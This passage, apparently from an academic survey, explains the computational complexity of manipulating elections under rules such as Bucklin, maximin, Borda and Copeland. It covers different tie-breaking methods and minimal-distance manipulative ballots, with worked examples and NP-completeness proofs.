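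Let M be the number of ballots needed for a majority, and let ℓ be the first round in which some candidate has M of the other voters' ballots. The count ends in round ℓ at the latest. If it ends in an earlier round i, every winner has exactly M−1 of the other ballots in that round and gets its last vote from the manipulator. Such a candidate can be in one of two situations:

- If it first reaches M−1 ballots in round i, it wins whenever the manipulator ranks it i-th or higher.
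- If it reached M−1 ballots earlier, it wins in round i only if the manipulator ranks it exactly i-th. If it is any higher, the count ends sooner.

At most one candidate who reached M−1 earlier can therefore win in round i, and the manipulator should choose the most valuable such candidate. Among those who first reach M−1 in round i, the manipulator only has to decide how many to include, then pick the most valuable ones. Candidates who cannot win in round i fill the other high places. If there are too few of them, that number of winners is impossible in round i. With m candidates, there are at most about m² combinations of a round and a number of winners to try.

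Under simplified Bucklin, the same method handles round ℓ, except that the candidates who already have a majority always win. Classic Bucklin differs only in round ℓ, because in earlier rounds every winner has exactly M ballots. Let d be the largest number of the other ballots that count for any candidate in round ℓ. If the manipulator ranks one or more of the candidates with d ballots in the top ℓ, the ones ranked there reach d+1 and are the only winners. If the manipulator ranks all the candidates with d ballots lower, they all win, along with any candidates the manipulator raises from d−1 to d. In each case, the manipulator again chooses a number of winners and takes the most valuable candidates available.

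In an example from the thesis, the five other voters rank the candidates abdc, adbc, badc, bcda and dcab. The manipulator's utilities are 10 for d, 5 for b, 2 for c and 1 for a, and a majority is four ballots. With the honest ballot dbca, b alone reaches a majority in round two and wins, giving the manipulator utility 5. With the ballot cdba, no candidate reaches a majority until round three, when a, b and d all do. Under simplified Bucklin these three tie, and the manipulator's average utility is 16/3, about 5.33. Under classic Bucklin d wins, giving utility 10, because it has six ballots in round three, while b has five and a has four.

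### Maximin: hard when several candidates have value

For maximin with general utilities, Obraztsova and colleagues proved that deciding whether some ballot reaches a given expected utility is NP-complete. This holds even when the manipulator assigns utility 0 to one candidate and 1 to all the others.

They start from the feedback vertex set problem, a standard NP-complete problem. Given a graph of points connected by arrows, it asks whether deleting at most t points can remove every directed cycle, or route along the arrows that returns to its start. From a graph with q points, they construct an election with one candidate for each point, plus w. An arrow from x to y makes x a parent of y, meaning an opponent against whom y does worst. On the other voters' ballots, w is one vote ahead of every other candidate.

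Candidate w wins or ties whatever the manipulator does, so the manipulator should rank w last and make as many other candidates as possible tie with it. If r candidates tie with w, the expected utility is r/(r+1). To tie with w, a candidate must gain a vote against each of its parents, so the manipulator must rank it above all of them.

This is why the problem is harder than electing p. Ranking one parent above a rival is enough to hold the rival's score down, but a candidate's score rises only if all its parents are ranked below it. The candidates in a cycle cannot all be above their parents, since the lowest of them is below its parent in the cycle. In the seven-voter election, for example, p is a parent of b, b is a parent of a, and a is a parent of p, so no ballot raises all three scores.

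Conversely, if a group of candidates contains no cycle, the manipulator can rank each of them above its parents and put the whole group at the top. The maximum number of candidates that can join the tie is therefore the size of the largest group without a cycle. The manipulator can reach an expected utility of (q−t)/(q−t+1) exactly when deleting some set of at most t points removes every cycle from the original graph.

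### Maximin: easy when only p has value

If the manipulator cares only about p, the aim is again to keep rivals from gaining votes, and the problem is back in P. As in the co-winner search, p has no chance if any rival was two or more votes ahead on the other ballots, and rivals that were one vote ahead must not gain a vote. Rivals that were level with p now matter too. Each one that gains a vote ties with p, so as few as possible should gain one.

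Obraztsova and colleagues solve this by extending the search through the parent graph:

1. Put p first, then every rival that was behind p, then any rival with a parent already on the ballot, for as long as there is one.
2. If some rivals are left over, find a cycle among them and collapse it into a single point, which keeps the arrows that entered or left the cycle. Repeat until no cycles remain. Each point now stands for one rival or a group of rivals.
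3. Look at each point that no arrow enters. If its group contains only rivals that were ahead of p, stop, because p cannot win. Otherwise, start the group with a rival that was level with p and follow the arrows, so that every other member comes after one of its parents.
4. Place the remaining rivals in the same way, each after a parent.

On the manipulator's best ballot, p ties with exactly one member of each group that no arrow enters. On any ballot, the highest-ranked member of such a group gains a vote, because all its parents are in the group and so ranked below it. The other members need not gain one, because the manipulator can rank each of them below a parent. If there are g such groups, p's best chance of winning is 1/(g+1).

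Obraztsova gives an example with five rivals, all level with p. Rivals c, d and f form a cycle that no arrow enters, and a and b can each be ranked below a parent in that cycle. The ballot p, c, d, f, a, b leaves p tied only with c, so p wins with probability 1/2. Ranking a directly below p would also raise a's score and cut p's chance to at most 1/3. The usual co-winner search would accept either ballot, because it does not count how many rivals tie with p.

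*Manipulation with Randomized Tie-Breaking under Maximin* (Zuckerman and Rosenschein, 2012) extends this result to a manipulator who gives k candidates utility 1 and the rest utility 0. Only the valued candidates with the highest maximin score on the other ballots matter. The manipulator ranks these first and uses the cycle method to keep the scores of as many other candidates as possible from rising. The order of the candidates at the top doesn't affect any other candidate's score, so the algorithm tries all of their orders (at most k!) and keeps the one that raises the most of their scores.

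The total time is O(k!k² + (n+m)m²), which is polynomial for any fixed k. With five valued candidates there are at most 120 orders to try, but with fifteen there are about 1.3 trillion. When k = m−1, every candidate but one has value, and Obraztsova and colleagues proved that this case is NP-complete.

Zuckerman and Rosenschein also found a shortcut. If two of the leading valued candidates are parents of each other, then all the leading valued candidates are. Two such candidates have equal scores, and the two counts in their contest add up to the number of other ballots, so each score is half that number. Every other leading valued candidate has the same score, so it must tie with each of the others. The manipulator can then raise the score of only one of them, whatever order they are ranked in, so there is no need to try every order.

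### Drawing a ballot instead of a candidate

Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013), in a paper also titled *Ties Matter*, studied breaking ties by drawing one of the submitted ballots at random and electing the tied candidate ranked highest on it. The Schulze method, which organisations including Debian and Wikimedia use, breaks ties this way. Nicolaus Tideman proposed this tie-break for a voting rule of his own because, unlike a random draw among the tied candidates, it does not reward a faction for running near-copies of its candidate.

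The two methods can give tied candidates different chances of winning. Suppose half the voters vote a, b, c and the other half vote c, b, a, so that all three candidates tie under Borda. Drawing a candidate at random gives each a one-in-three chance, while drawing a ballot at random gives a and c a one-in-two chance each and b no chance.

The manipulator's ballot now helps decide who ties and may also be drawn to break the tie. In the seven-voter election under simplified Bucklin, every ballot the manipulator can cast leads to a tie between p, a and b. If the organisers draw a candidate, p's chance of winning is 1/3. If they draw a ballot, p's chance is 3/7 when the manipulator ranks p above a and b, and 2/7 otherwise.

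Aziz and colleagues ask whether the manipulator can give p at least a given chance of winning. For plurality, the manipulator should vote for p. For veto, it is enough to try each rival in last place. For k-approval with fixed k, the manipulator can put p first and try every choice of k−1 other candidates to approve. With m candidates, there are at most about m^(k−1) choices, so this takes polynomial time.

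If k can grow with the number of candidates, the problem becomes NP-complete. The proof uses Hall sets, which in terms of workers and jobs are groups of workers who can together do fewer jobs than there are workers in the group. Deciding whether a Hall set of a given size exists is NP-complete.

The election has a candidate for each worker and a ballot for each job. Each job's ballot ranks the workers who can do it above p and the others below p. Another candidate, w, is tied for the lead as long as the manipulator does not approve it, and is ranked above p on all the other voters' ballots that do not represent jobs. There are so few harmless candidates that the manipulator must also approve at least z workers, each of whom joins the tie.

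If the organisers draw a job's ballot, p wins only if none of the approved workers can do that job. The manipulator should therefore approve z workers who between them can do as few jobs as possible. The target probability is set so that p reaches it exactly when those workers can do fewer than z jobs between them, which makes them a Hall set. If the organisers instead broke the tie by drawing a candidate at random, the choice of workers would not matter, only their number.

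The same idea works for classic and simplified Bucklin, with the tie arising in a round that the manipulator cannot bring forward. Under Borda, each place is worth a different number of points, so the manipulator cannot make an arbitrary group of candidates tie. Aziz and colleagues so use a different NP-hard problem, MINSAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy as few conditions of the form "A or B" as possible. Each variable has two candidates, one for true and one for false, and exactly one of them joins the tie. Each condition has a ballot that ranks its two candidates above p, so p wins if the organisers draw the ballot of an unsatisfied condition.

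A tie can be broken by drawing a ballot or a candidate at random, and a 2013 paper proved that neither method is always the harder one to manipulate. Under Borda, manipulation is NP-complete when a ballot is drawn but easy when a candidate is drawn. The reverse is true for a voting rule designed for the proof. The paper left maximin and the Copeland rule open.

In practice, the choice between the two draws seldom affects the best vote. Aziz and colleagues generated about 420,000 Borda elections with up to 128 candidates and 129 voters, using four models of how voters rank candidates. Depending on the model, 2.2% to 3.9% of the elections had a tie. In 98.7% of the tied elections, the best vote when drawing a candidate was also the best when drawing a ballot. In all but seven elections, exhaustive search took less than an hour to find the best vote when drawing a ballot. NP-completeness gives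 little protection against manipulation in random elections like these, and it might help only in close ones.

### Tie-breaking rules that encode a logical formula

Manipulating Borda and maximin elections also becomes hard under some deterministic tie-breaking rules, including some that depend only on which candidates tie. Obraztsova and colleagues prove this with a rule that treats the tied set as a 3-SAT problem. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation.

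With v variables there are 2v literals, and therefore 2v(2v−1)(2v−2)/6 possible clauses. The election has one candidate for each possible clause, two for each variable, and four others, including the manipulator's favourite, c. The organisers break a tie as follows:

- A clause belongs to the formula if its candidate is in the tie.
- A variable is true or false according to which of its two candidates is in the tie.
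- If c is in the tie, exactly one candidate for each variable is too, and the values satisfy the formula, c wins.
- In every other case, the tied candidate who comes first in a fixed order wins.

The organisers can apply this rule quickly because checking whether given values satisfy a formula is easy, but the manipulator has to find those values, which is hard.

In the Borda version, a candidate w leads c by m−1 points on the other ballots. To elect c, the manipulator must put c first and w last, which brings them level. The candidates for the formula's clauses then each have only one safe position, just above w, and all end up in the tie, so the manipulator cannot change the formula. The manipulator can still choose which candidates go near the top. Either candidate for the first variable ties with c if placed second, either candidate for the second variable ties if placed third, and so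 on. Each choice sets the value of a variable, so a ballot that elects c gives a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

For maximin, the same tie-breaking rule works with a different set of ballots for the other voters. The clause candidates are tied from the start, and the order in which the manipulator ranks a few candidates determines which of the two candidates for each variable joins the tie.

This method cannot make every rule hard. Under k-approval with a fixed k, the tied set depends only on which k candidates the manipulator approves, so trying every set takes polynomial time if the tie-breaking rule depends only on the tied set and is quick to apply. Under veto, the manipulator has only m choices of last place to try. Obraztsova and colleagues extend the k-approval claim to values of k that grow like log m, but their search covers roughly m^k choices, which is more than polynomial for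 such k.

If the tie-breaking rule can also use the ballots, even plurality can become hard to manipulate. Obraztsova describes a rule in which the tied candidates encode a formula and the order of candidates on the manipulator's ballot, which comes last, encodes the values of its variables. The manipulator can easily bring about the right tie by voting for c, but then has to find values that satisfy the formula to fill in the rest of the ballot.

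No organisation would choose such a rule for its own sake, and Obraztsova leaves open the problem of finding natural tie-breaking rules that make manipulation hard. The chess tie-break in second-order Copeland was already an example for Copeland, and drawing a ballot at random is one for Borda, Bucklin and k-approval.

### The results by voting rule and tie-breaking method

In the table, P means that a single manipulator who knows all the other ballots can find the best ballot in polynomial time. When ties are broken by drawing a candidate at random, the manipulator may have any utilities over the candidates, but when they are broken by drawing a ballot, the manipulator's only aim is to maximize p's chance of winning. The last column gives the hardest case among deterministic tie-breaking rules that are quick to compute and depend only on which candidates are tied. Obraztsova and colleagues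 do not cover Bucklin under such rules.

| Voting rule | Fixed order | Drawn candidate | Drawn ballot | Hardest rule based on the tied set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | P | P | P | P |
| k-approval, k fixed | P | P | P | P |
| k-approval, k growing with m | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete if m is at most a fixed power of k |
| Borda | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Maximin | P | NP-complete; P if a fixed number of candidates have utility 1 and the rest 0 | open in 2013 | NP-complete |
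| Classic Bucklin | P | P | NP-complete | – |
| Simplified Bucklin | P | P | NP-complete | – |

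## Finding the successful ballot closest to the true ranking

The greedy procedure accepts any ballot that elects p, no matter how far it is from the voter's true ranking. Obraztsova and Elkind give three reasons why a voter may want the successful ballot closest to it. If ballots are public or might leak, friends and colleagues who roughly know the voter's views are less likely to notice a small change. A voter who feels uneasy about lying may find it easier to reorder two or three candidates than the whole list. Others may want to keep their real favourites near the top, even those with no chance of winning.

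In *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice*, Bailey and Tovey use a similar assumption, which they call minimal dishonesty, to predict how strategic voters behave, and they cite data from economic experiments to support it. *Conditions for Stability in Strategic Matching* (2021) defines a weaker assumption, partial honesty, as being completely honest unless a lie brings a strictly better outcome. It is weaker because it does not limit the size of the lie.

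Obraztsova cites a proof that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still holds when voters can only swap two adjacent candidates, so voting rules are open to manipulation even through very small lies.

The greedy ballot can be further from the truth than necessary because it always puts p first and because it fills the other places with any safe rival. Suppose that four other voters in a Borda election vote as follows:

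- p, a, b, e, d
- b, p, a, d, e
- a, e, p, d, b
- b, d, e, a, p

The other voters give p 9 points, a and b 10 each, d 5 and e 6. The manipulator's true ranking is d, e, p, a, b, but d and e cannot win, so the manipulator tries to elect p. The honest ballot leaves p and a tied on 11. The greedy procedure moves p above both d and e, which is more than p needs. The ballot d, p, e, a, b swaps only p and e, keeps d first, and gives p 12 points to a's 11.

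### Three ways to measure a lie

Obraztsova and Elkind measure the distance between a ballot and the true ranking in three ways:

- The **swap distance** is the number of pairs of candidates that the two rankings put in opposite orders.
- The **footrule distance** adds up how many places each candidate has moved.
- The **maximum displacement distance** is the largest number of places that any one candidate has moved.

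If the true ranking is p, a, b, c and the ballot is p, c, b, a, the ballot reverses all three pairs among a, b and c, so the swap distance is 3. Candidates a and c each move two places and b stays put, so the footrule distance is 4 and the maximum displacement is 2.

The swap distance is so called because it is also the smallest number of exchanges of neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. *Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009) includes a short proof. Every reversed pair has to change places at some point, so it takes at least one exchange per reversed pair. One per pair is enough, because as long as any pair is reversed, some pair of neighbours is too, and exchanging them removes one reversed pair without creating another.

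Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule distance is at least the swap distance and at most twice the swap distance.

### Scoring rules: take the candidates in true order

Under a scoring rule, p's place on the ballot determines p's final total, and so determines which places are safe for each rival. Obraztsova and Elkind therefore try each place f for p in turn and find the closest successful ballot with p there:

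1. Put p in place f, which gives it a total of T = s(p) + α_f. Fill the other places with the rivals in their true order.
2. Take the rivals one at a time, also in true order. If the next rival x is in a safe place, where its total is less than T, fix it there.
3. If not, fix x in the nearest safe place below that is still free, meaning that neither p nor a fixed rival has it. Move the unfixed rivals in between up to close the gap.
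4. If x has no such place, give up on this f, because no ballot with p in place f works.

This produces at most m ballots, and the manipulator casts the one with the smallest swap distance.

In the seven-voter election under Borda, with p first, the starting ballot is p, a, b, c. Candidate a is safe only in last place, so the algorithm fixes it there and moves b and c up, which gives p, b, c, a. Candidate b is unsafe in second place but safe in third, so it swaps with c. The resulting ballot is p, c, b, a, which is three swaps from the true ranking. No ballot with p in a lower place works.

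The five-candidate election shows why the algorithm has to try several values of f. With p third, its true place, both a and b are safe only in last place, so the algorithm fails. With p second, every rival is safe where it starts, and the ballot is one swap from the true ranking. With p first, it is two swaps away.

Step 4 gives up only when it should. Suppose rival x has no safe place left, and let h be the lowest free place. Every place below h belongs to p or to a rival that the algorithm has already fixed. Each of those rivals was placed below h while h was free, so h must have been unsafe for it. Since h is also unsafe for x, these rivals and x all need places below h, and there is one place too few.

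An exchange argument shows that any ballot the algorithm completes is the closest successful ballot for its value of f. Suppose another successful ballot L with p in place f is at least as close. Let x be the first candidate, in true order, that the two ballots rank differently. L cannot rank x higher, because the algorithm gave x the highest safe place that the candidates before it had left free. So L ranks x lower and puts some candidate y, whom the voter truly ranks below x, in the place that the algorithm gave x. Now exchange x and y on L.

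- The ballot still elects p alone, because x moves to a place that is safe for it, and y only moves down.
- The pair x and y is no longer reversed.
- A candidate z that L ranks between them is in at most as many reversed pairs with x and y as before. If z truly belongs between x and y, both pairs were reversed and now neither is. Otherwise, one pair was reversed before the exchange and one is after it.

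The exchange therefore brings L strictly closer to the truth, so L was not a closest ballot.

Checking each value of f takes O(m² log(nα₁)) time, where the logarithm allows for totals with many digits. Trying all m values therefore takes O(m³ log(nα₁)) time. With 20 candidates, that is on the order of 8,000 comparisons, after the program has added up the other ballots.

Since a rival that is safe in one place is safe in every lower place, a program can get the same ballot by filling the places from the top down, each time picking the safe rival whom the voter truly ranks highest. This is the greedy procedure with p's place fixed in advance and a rule for choosing among safe rivals.

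### The same code for Bucklin

The proofs above use only two facts about safe places. Once p's place is fixed, whether a place is safe for a rival doesn't depend on where the other rivals stand, and a rival that moves down from a safe place remains safe. Both facts also hold for Bucklin, where the early and deciding counts determine which places are safe, so Obraztsova and Elkind run the same algorithm with a different test for "safe". The program must recompute the deciding round and p's count in it for each f, because placing p lower can delay its majority or make it smaller. The argument covers both versions of Bucklin.

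In the seven-voter election under classic Bucklin, if the manipulator ranks p first, a and b are each safe only in the last two places. The algorithm moves a to third place and then b to fourth, which leaves c second. The resulting ballot p, c, a, b is two swaps from the true ranking. If p is second, the best ballot is c, p, a, b, which is three swaps away. If p is third or fourth, no ballot works, because p has only four ballots in round two, the same as a and b already have.

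### Matching candidates to places

The footrule distance is the sum of the number of places each candidate moves, so a standard matching algorithm can minimise it. For each place f for p, every rival is linked to each place that is safe for it, and the link's weight is the number of places the rival would move. The successful ballots with p in place f are then exactly the pairings that use these links to give every rival its own place. The pairing with the smallest total weight gives the closest ballot for that f, and the ballot's distance is that weight plus the number of places p moves.

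For each f, building the links takes O(m² log(nα₁)) time and finding the pairing with the smallest total distance takes O(m³) time. The swap distance does not fit this method because it depends on the relative order of pairs of candidates, which a single candidate's position does not determine.

Minimizing the maximum displacement requires no weights on the links. The manipulator can succeed without moving any candidate more than k places exactly when, for some place f for p within k places of p's true place, there is a complete pairing that uses only links moving a rival by at most k. The answer is the smallest k that succeeds, and there are at most m values to try. Both methods also work for Bucklin, with its own safe places.

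### Maximin: choosing which candidates to raise

Under maximin, a constrained rival only has to be ranked below one of its parents. If it has several, the manipulator must choose which to raise, and a single parent may meet this requirement for many rivals.

Suppose the true ranking is p, a, b, c, d, e, and that a, b and c are constrained for the unique-winner goal while d and e are free. Candidate e is a parent of a, b and c, and d is a parent of a only. A theorem David McGarvey proved in 1953 guarantees that some set of ballots produces this pattern.

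For scoring rules, the best method was to fill each place from the top with the safe rival whom the voter truly ranks highest. Here that method puts d second, because d is the highest-ranked safe rival at that point, and gives p, d, a, e, b, c, which is five swaps from the true ranking. Raising e alone gives p, e, a, b, c, d, which is four swaps away.

With many rivals, this choice becomes the set cover problem. Obraztsova and Elkind start from a set-cover problem with t items and r sets, and construct an election with these candidates besides p:

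- one constrained rival for each item
- one free candidate for each set, called a coverer here, which is a parent of exactly the rivals whose items are in the set
- 2r other free candidates, the fillers

The manipulator truly ranks p first, then the item rivals, then the fillers, then the coverers. The honest ballot leaves p tied with the item rivals. To make p the only winner, the manipulator must keep p first and rank every item rival below at least one of its coverers, so the raised coverers must form a set cover.

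The fillers add to the number of swaps needed to raise each coverer. Let h be the number of sets in the smallest cover. If the manipulator raises only the h coverers for that cover to the places below p, each passes t item rivals, 2r fillers and fewer than r other coverers. Duplicating sets ensures that t is at most r, so the total is at most 4hr swaps.

Every successful ballot is at least 2hr swaps away from the true ranking. To show this, we go through the item rivals on such a ballot and pair each one with an unpaired coverer of it that the ballot ranks above it, skipping the rival if all such coverers are already paired. The paired coverers cover every item, so there are at least h pairs. In each pair, the true ranking puts the item rival above the coverer, with all 2r fillers between them. The ballot reverses the order of the pair, so each filler must have swapped with at least one of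 the two. Each pair therefore requires at least 2r swaps, and no swap counts for two pairs because the pairs have no candidates in common.

The smallest number of swaps therefore lies between 2hr and 4hr, which determines h to within a factor of two. So a polynomial-time algorithm that approximated this number within a factor ρ would approximate set cover within a factor 2ρ. Ran Raz and Shmuel Safra proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate set cover within a certain constant times log t. Obraztsova and Elkind conclude that, for some constant δ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a successful maximin ballot within δ log m times the smallest swap distance, unless P equals NP.

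Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, later strengthened the set-cover result by proving that it is NP-hard to approximate set cover within a factor of (1−ε) ln t for any ε > 0. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021) gives this as the current bound. Through the reduction, it rules out any guarantee better than about half of ln t for the swap distance, where t is the number of item rivals. This limit grows slowly and is about 3.5 when t is 1,000.

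The same conclusion holds for the footrule distance, with a smaller constant, because the two distances are always within a factor of two of each other. For maximum displacement, Obraztsova and Elkind proved only that the problem is NP-complete. In the proof, which Obraztsova's thesis gives in full, chains of parents force a candidate the voter truly ranks near the top below all the item rivals, and therefore below every coverer the manipulator uses. Each extra coverer pushes that candidate one place further down, so a limit on displacement limits the number of coverers. But the chains alone move the candidate more than 2rt places, so a few extra coverers increase the displacement by only a small proportion. The proof therefore does not rule out a good approximation, and whether one exists was an open problem in 2012.

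### The smallest lie in the seven-voter election

The voter's true ranking is p, a, b, c. The ballot p, c, b, a elects p alone under Borda, maximin and classic Bucklin, but if we measure distance in swaps, it is the closest such ballot to the true ranking only under Borda.

| Rule | Closest ballot by swaps | Swap distance | Footrule distance | Maximum displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | p, b, a, c | 1 | 2 | 1 |
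| Classic Bucklin | p, c, a, b | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Borda | p, c, b, a | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Maximin only requires b to be ranked above a. Classic Bucklin requires c to be ranked above both a and b, and under Borda only p, c, b, a elects p alone. Footrule and maximum displacement give the same minimum distance for classic Bucklin and Borda. Under classic Bucklin, they also rate p, c, a, b and p, c, b, a as equally close to the true ranking, although the second takes one more swap.

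Maximin needs the smallest lie in the seven-voter election, although it is the only one of these rules for which finding the smallest lie is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations a program may have to compare in large elections. In this election there are no combinations to compare, because a and b have only one parent each.

If a small change to the true ranking is enough, the manipulator can find it easily under any rule whose votes are quick to count. With 20 candidates there are 19 pairs of neighbours to swap, so there are only 19³ = 6,859 sequences of three swaps, and the manipulator can try them all. In general, this search takes polynomial time if either the number of swaps or the footrule distance has a fixed limit. With a fixed limit on maximum displacement, it can take exponential time. For example, if we cut the true ranking into blocks of three and shuffle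 each block, no candidate moves more than two places, but with 60 candidates this gives 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, ballots.

### Unequal swaps and many small lies

The swap distance counts every exchange of two candidates equally, but a voter might find some exchanges much more embarrassing than others. Elkind and colleagues therefore give each exchange its own weight. They proved that, with these weights, finding the successful change with the lowest total weight is NP-complete for k-approval when k grows with the number of candidates, even if the election has only one voter.

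In their construction, p is last and must reach the top k. It can pass one group of candidates for free, but they are at the top of the ballot, above a second group, and there is a price for passing each member of that second group. Bringing a member of the first group down within p's reach means swapping it with members of the second, which is free for some pairs and too expensive for others. The voter therefore has to find a large subset of each group such that every swap between the two subsets is free, which is a known NP-complete problem on graphs. In 2012 Obraztsova and Elkind listed the case of one voter with arbitrary prices as a question for further work on scoring rules, but this earlier proof had already answered it for k-approval with growing k and the co-winner goal.

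In *Local Distance Constrained Bribery in Voting*, Dey (2019) keeps the plain distances but lets an outsider change every ballot slightly to make a chosen candidate the only winner. If each ballot may change by one swap, the problem is NP-complete for Borda, maximin and classic Bucklin. For simplified Bucklin, and for k-approval with a fixed k of at least 2, the problem can be solved in polynomial time with one swap per ballot but is NP-complete with two.

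The two Bucklin rules differ even more under maximum displacement. The outsider's problem takes polynomial time with simplified Bucklin, whatever the limit on how far candidates may move, but with classic Bucklin it is NP-complete as soon as each candidate may move one place. Dey knew of no earlier natural problem that was easy for simplified Bucklin and NP-complete for the classic rule.

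## A second manipulator, or a different rule

The greedy procedure works because the manipulator has only one ballot to fill and each candidate's score depends only on which candidates are ranked below it there. Second-order Copeland, the single transferable vote and ranked pairs have no such score, and manipulating them is NP-complete even for one voter. With a second manipulator, Borda and maximin also become NP-complete to manipulate, while both versions of Bucklin can still be manipulated in polynomial time by groups of any size.

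### Second-order Copeland: a formula hidden in tied contests

The Copeland rule elects the candidate with the most wins minus losses in head-to-head contests. Second-order Copeland breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the opponents each tied candidate has beaten and electing the candidate with the largest sum. When Bartholdi and colleagues wrote, the international and US chess federations used this tie-break or close variants of it. Plain Copeland meets the greedy procedure's conditions, but the tie-break violates them, because a win for one candidate also raises the tie-break score of everyone who beat that candidate.

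Suppose the other voters' ballots produce these results among five candidates:

- p beats a, y and z
- a beats x, y and z
- x beats p and z
- y beats z
- x and y tie

Every decided contest has a margin of two votes, so one more ballot can change only the result of the tied contest between x and y. After that ballot, every contest has a winner, and counting wins gives the same result as counting wins minus losses.

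| Manipulator's ballot | | p | a | x | y | z | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x above y | contests won | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| | tie-break sum | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | – | p, a and x |
| y above x | contests won | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | |
| | tie-break sum | 5 | 4 | – | – | – | p |

A voter whose second choice is x must therefore rank x below y to make p the sole winner. The ballots p, x, y, a, z and p, y, x, a, z rank the same candidates below p but give p different tie-break sums. The greedy procedure cannot compute p's final score after putting p first, so it has no score to compare the rivals' scores with.

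Bartholdi and colleagues say the problem is hard because ranking a favourite high can raise rivals' scores. If p wins one more contest, every rival who beat p gains in the tie-break. This alone cannot cost p the election, because p's Copeland score also rises and counts before the tie-break. The difficulty comes from contests among the other candidates, which affect the tie-break sums of p and its rivals.

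With one tied contest, the manipulator has two outcomes to compare. With v tied contests between separate pairs of candidates, one ballot can decide each contest either way, which gives 2^v combinations. Bartholdi and colleagues use these choices to encode a version of 3-SAT in which every variable appears in exactly four clauses:

- Each variable has two candidates, one for the variable and one for its negation. They tie on the other voters' ballots, and the one that loses after the manipulator votes counts as true.
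- Each clause has a candidate that beats the three literals in the clause and loses to all other literals.
- Whatever the manipulator does, p and the clause candidates tie for the highest Copeland score.
- Before the manipulator votes, each clause candidate is three points behind p in the tie-break.

A clause candidate gains one point for each of its three literals that wins its contest. It catches up with p only if all three win, meaning all three are false. So p is the only winner exactly when every clause contains a true literal.

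The construction also needs 30 filler candidates per clause and one more candidate to balance the scores. Bartholdi and colleagues start with pairs of opposite ballots, so that every contest is a tie. For each contest that should have a winner, they swap the last two candidates on one ballot, which creates a margin of two votes without changing any other contest. For a formula with 40 clauses and 30 variables, the election has 1,302 candidates and about 1.7 million voters, and the manipulator has about a billion combinations to choose from.

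The same proof applies to chess tournaments. When tie-breaks will decide the winner, it is NP-complete to determine whether some set of results in the final round would make a given player win.

### Rules that work in steps

The single transferable vote repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on the ballot. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that deciding whether one voter can manipulate this rule is NP-complete.

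Under instant-runoff voting (IRV), a ballot counts only for its highest remaining candidate, so its effect depends on who has already been eliminated. An early vote for a weak candidate can change who is eliminated next, and that can change every later round. With three candidates, IRV is the same as plurality with runoff, so the earlier 16-voter election also shows that moving the winner up can make it lose under IRV. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) still lists a 2007 algorithm as the best exact method for manipulation by groups. It runs in O(m!·n) time, where m! is the number of possible rankings.

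Adding elimination rounds often makes an easily manipulated rule hard to manipulate. One voter can easily manipulate the veto rule, but Davies, Narodytska and Walsh (2012), in *Eliminating the Weakest Link*, proved that manipulation is NP-complete if the candidate with the most last places leaves in each round. In their proof, the manipulator's lowest rankings determine which of two candidates leaves at several points in the count. Each of these choices puts a set into a collection or leaves it out, and later rounds test whether the collection covers every item in a list. They also designed an artificial rule that is hard to manipulate but becomes easy when elimination rounds are added, so elimination does not always make manipulation harder.

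In each round, Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, and Nanson's rule removes every candidate with a below-average score. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules* that manipulation by one voter is NP-complete under both rules.

Ranked pairs locks in the head-to-head results from most to least decisive, skipping any that contradict results already locked in. The candidate at the top of the resulting ranking wins. In 2009, Xia and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete for a single voter, again by encoding a 3-SAT formula.

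For each clause, the election has a candidate that beats p by 20 votes. Candidate p can still win if a chain of locked results already leads from p down to that candidate, because the candidate's win over p would then contradict the chain. Ranking p first reduces the margin of that win to 19. Some links in the chains also have a margin of 20, which the manipulator's ballot changes to 19 or 21, and this decides whether the link locks before the win over p. Each variable's value determines which links are strong enough, and p wins when every clause has a complete chain.

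A rule that relies on head-to-head results is not necessarily hard to manipulate. The Schulze method uses them, and *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) proves that groups of any size can manipulate it in polynomial time.

### Bucklin and k-approval: count the places

Suppose now that t manipulators with equal votes cooperate to elect p, and that n includes all of them. Under simplified Bucklin, all that matters for each rival is how many of their ballots rank it in the top r\* places, where r\* is the deciding round. Xia and colleagues therefore solve the problem by counting:

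1. Put p first on all t ballots. Let r\* be the first round in which p then has a majority of all n ballots.
2. For each rival, count the other voters' ballots that rank it in the top r\*. If any rival has a majority already, stop, because p cannot win alone. Otherwise, the rival's allowance is the number of further top-r\* places it can take while staying short of a majority, up to a maximum of t.
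3. The manipulators have t(r\*−1) places to fill below p in the top r\*. If the allowances add up to less than this, stop.
4. Go round the t ballots in turn, filling the places with one rival after another until each has used its allowance or the places run out. Fill the rest of the ballots in any order.

Each rival's places are on successive ballots and its allowance is at most t, so no rival appears twice on the same ballot. If the allowances are too small, every set of ballots gives some rival a majority by round r\*, so p cannot win alone.

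In the seven-voter election, simplified Bucklin always ended in a tie between p, a and b with one manipulator, but two manipulators can make p win alone. There are now eight ballots, so a majority rises from four to five. In round two p reaches six, while a and b have four top-two places each and an allowance of zero. Candidate c has an allowance of two, which is enough for both manipulators to rank c second.

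For classic Bucklin, Faliszewski and colleagues use two such checks. The manipulators must be able to fill their first r\* − 1 places without giving a rival a majority before round r\*, and their first r\* places without letting a rival match p's count in round r\*.

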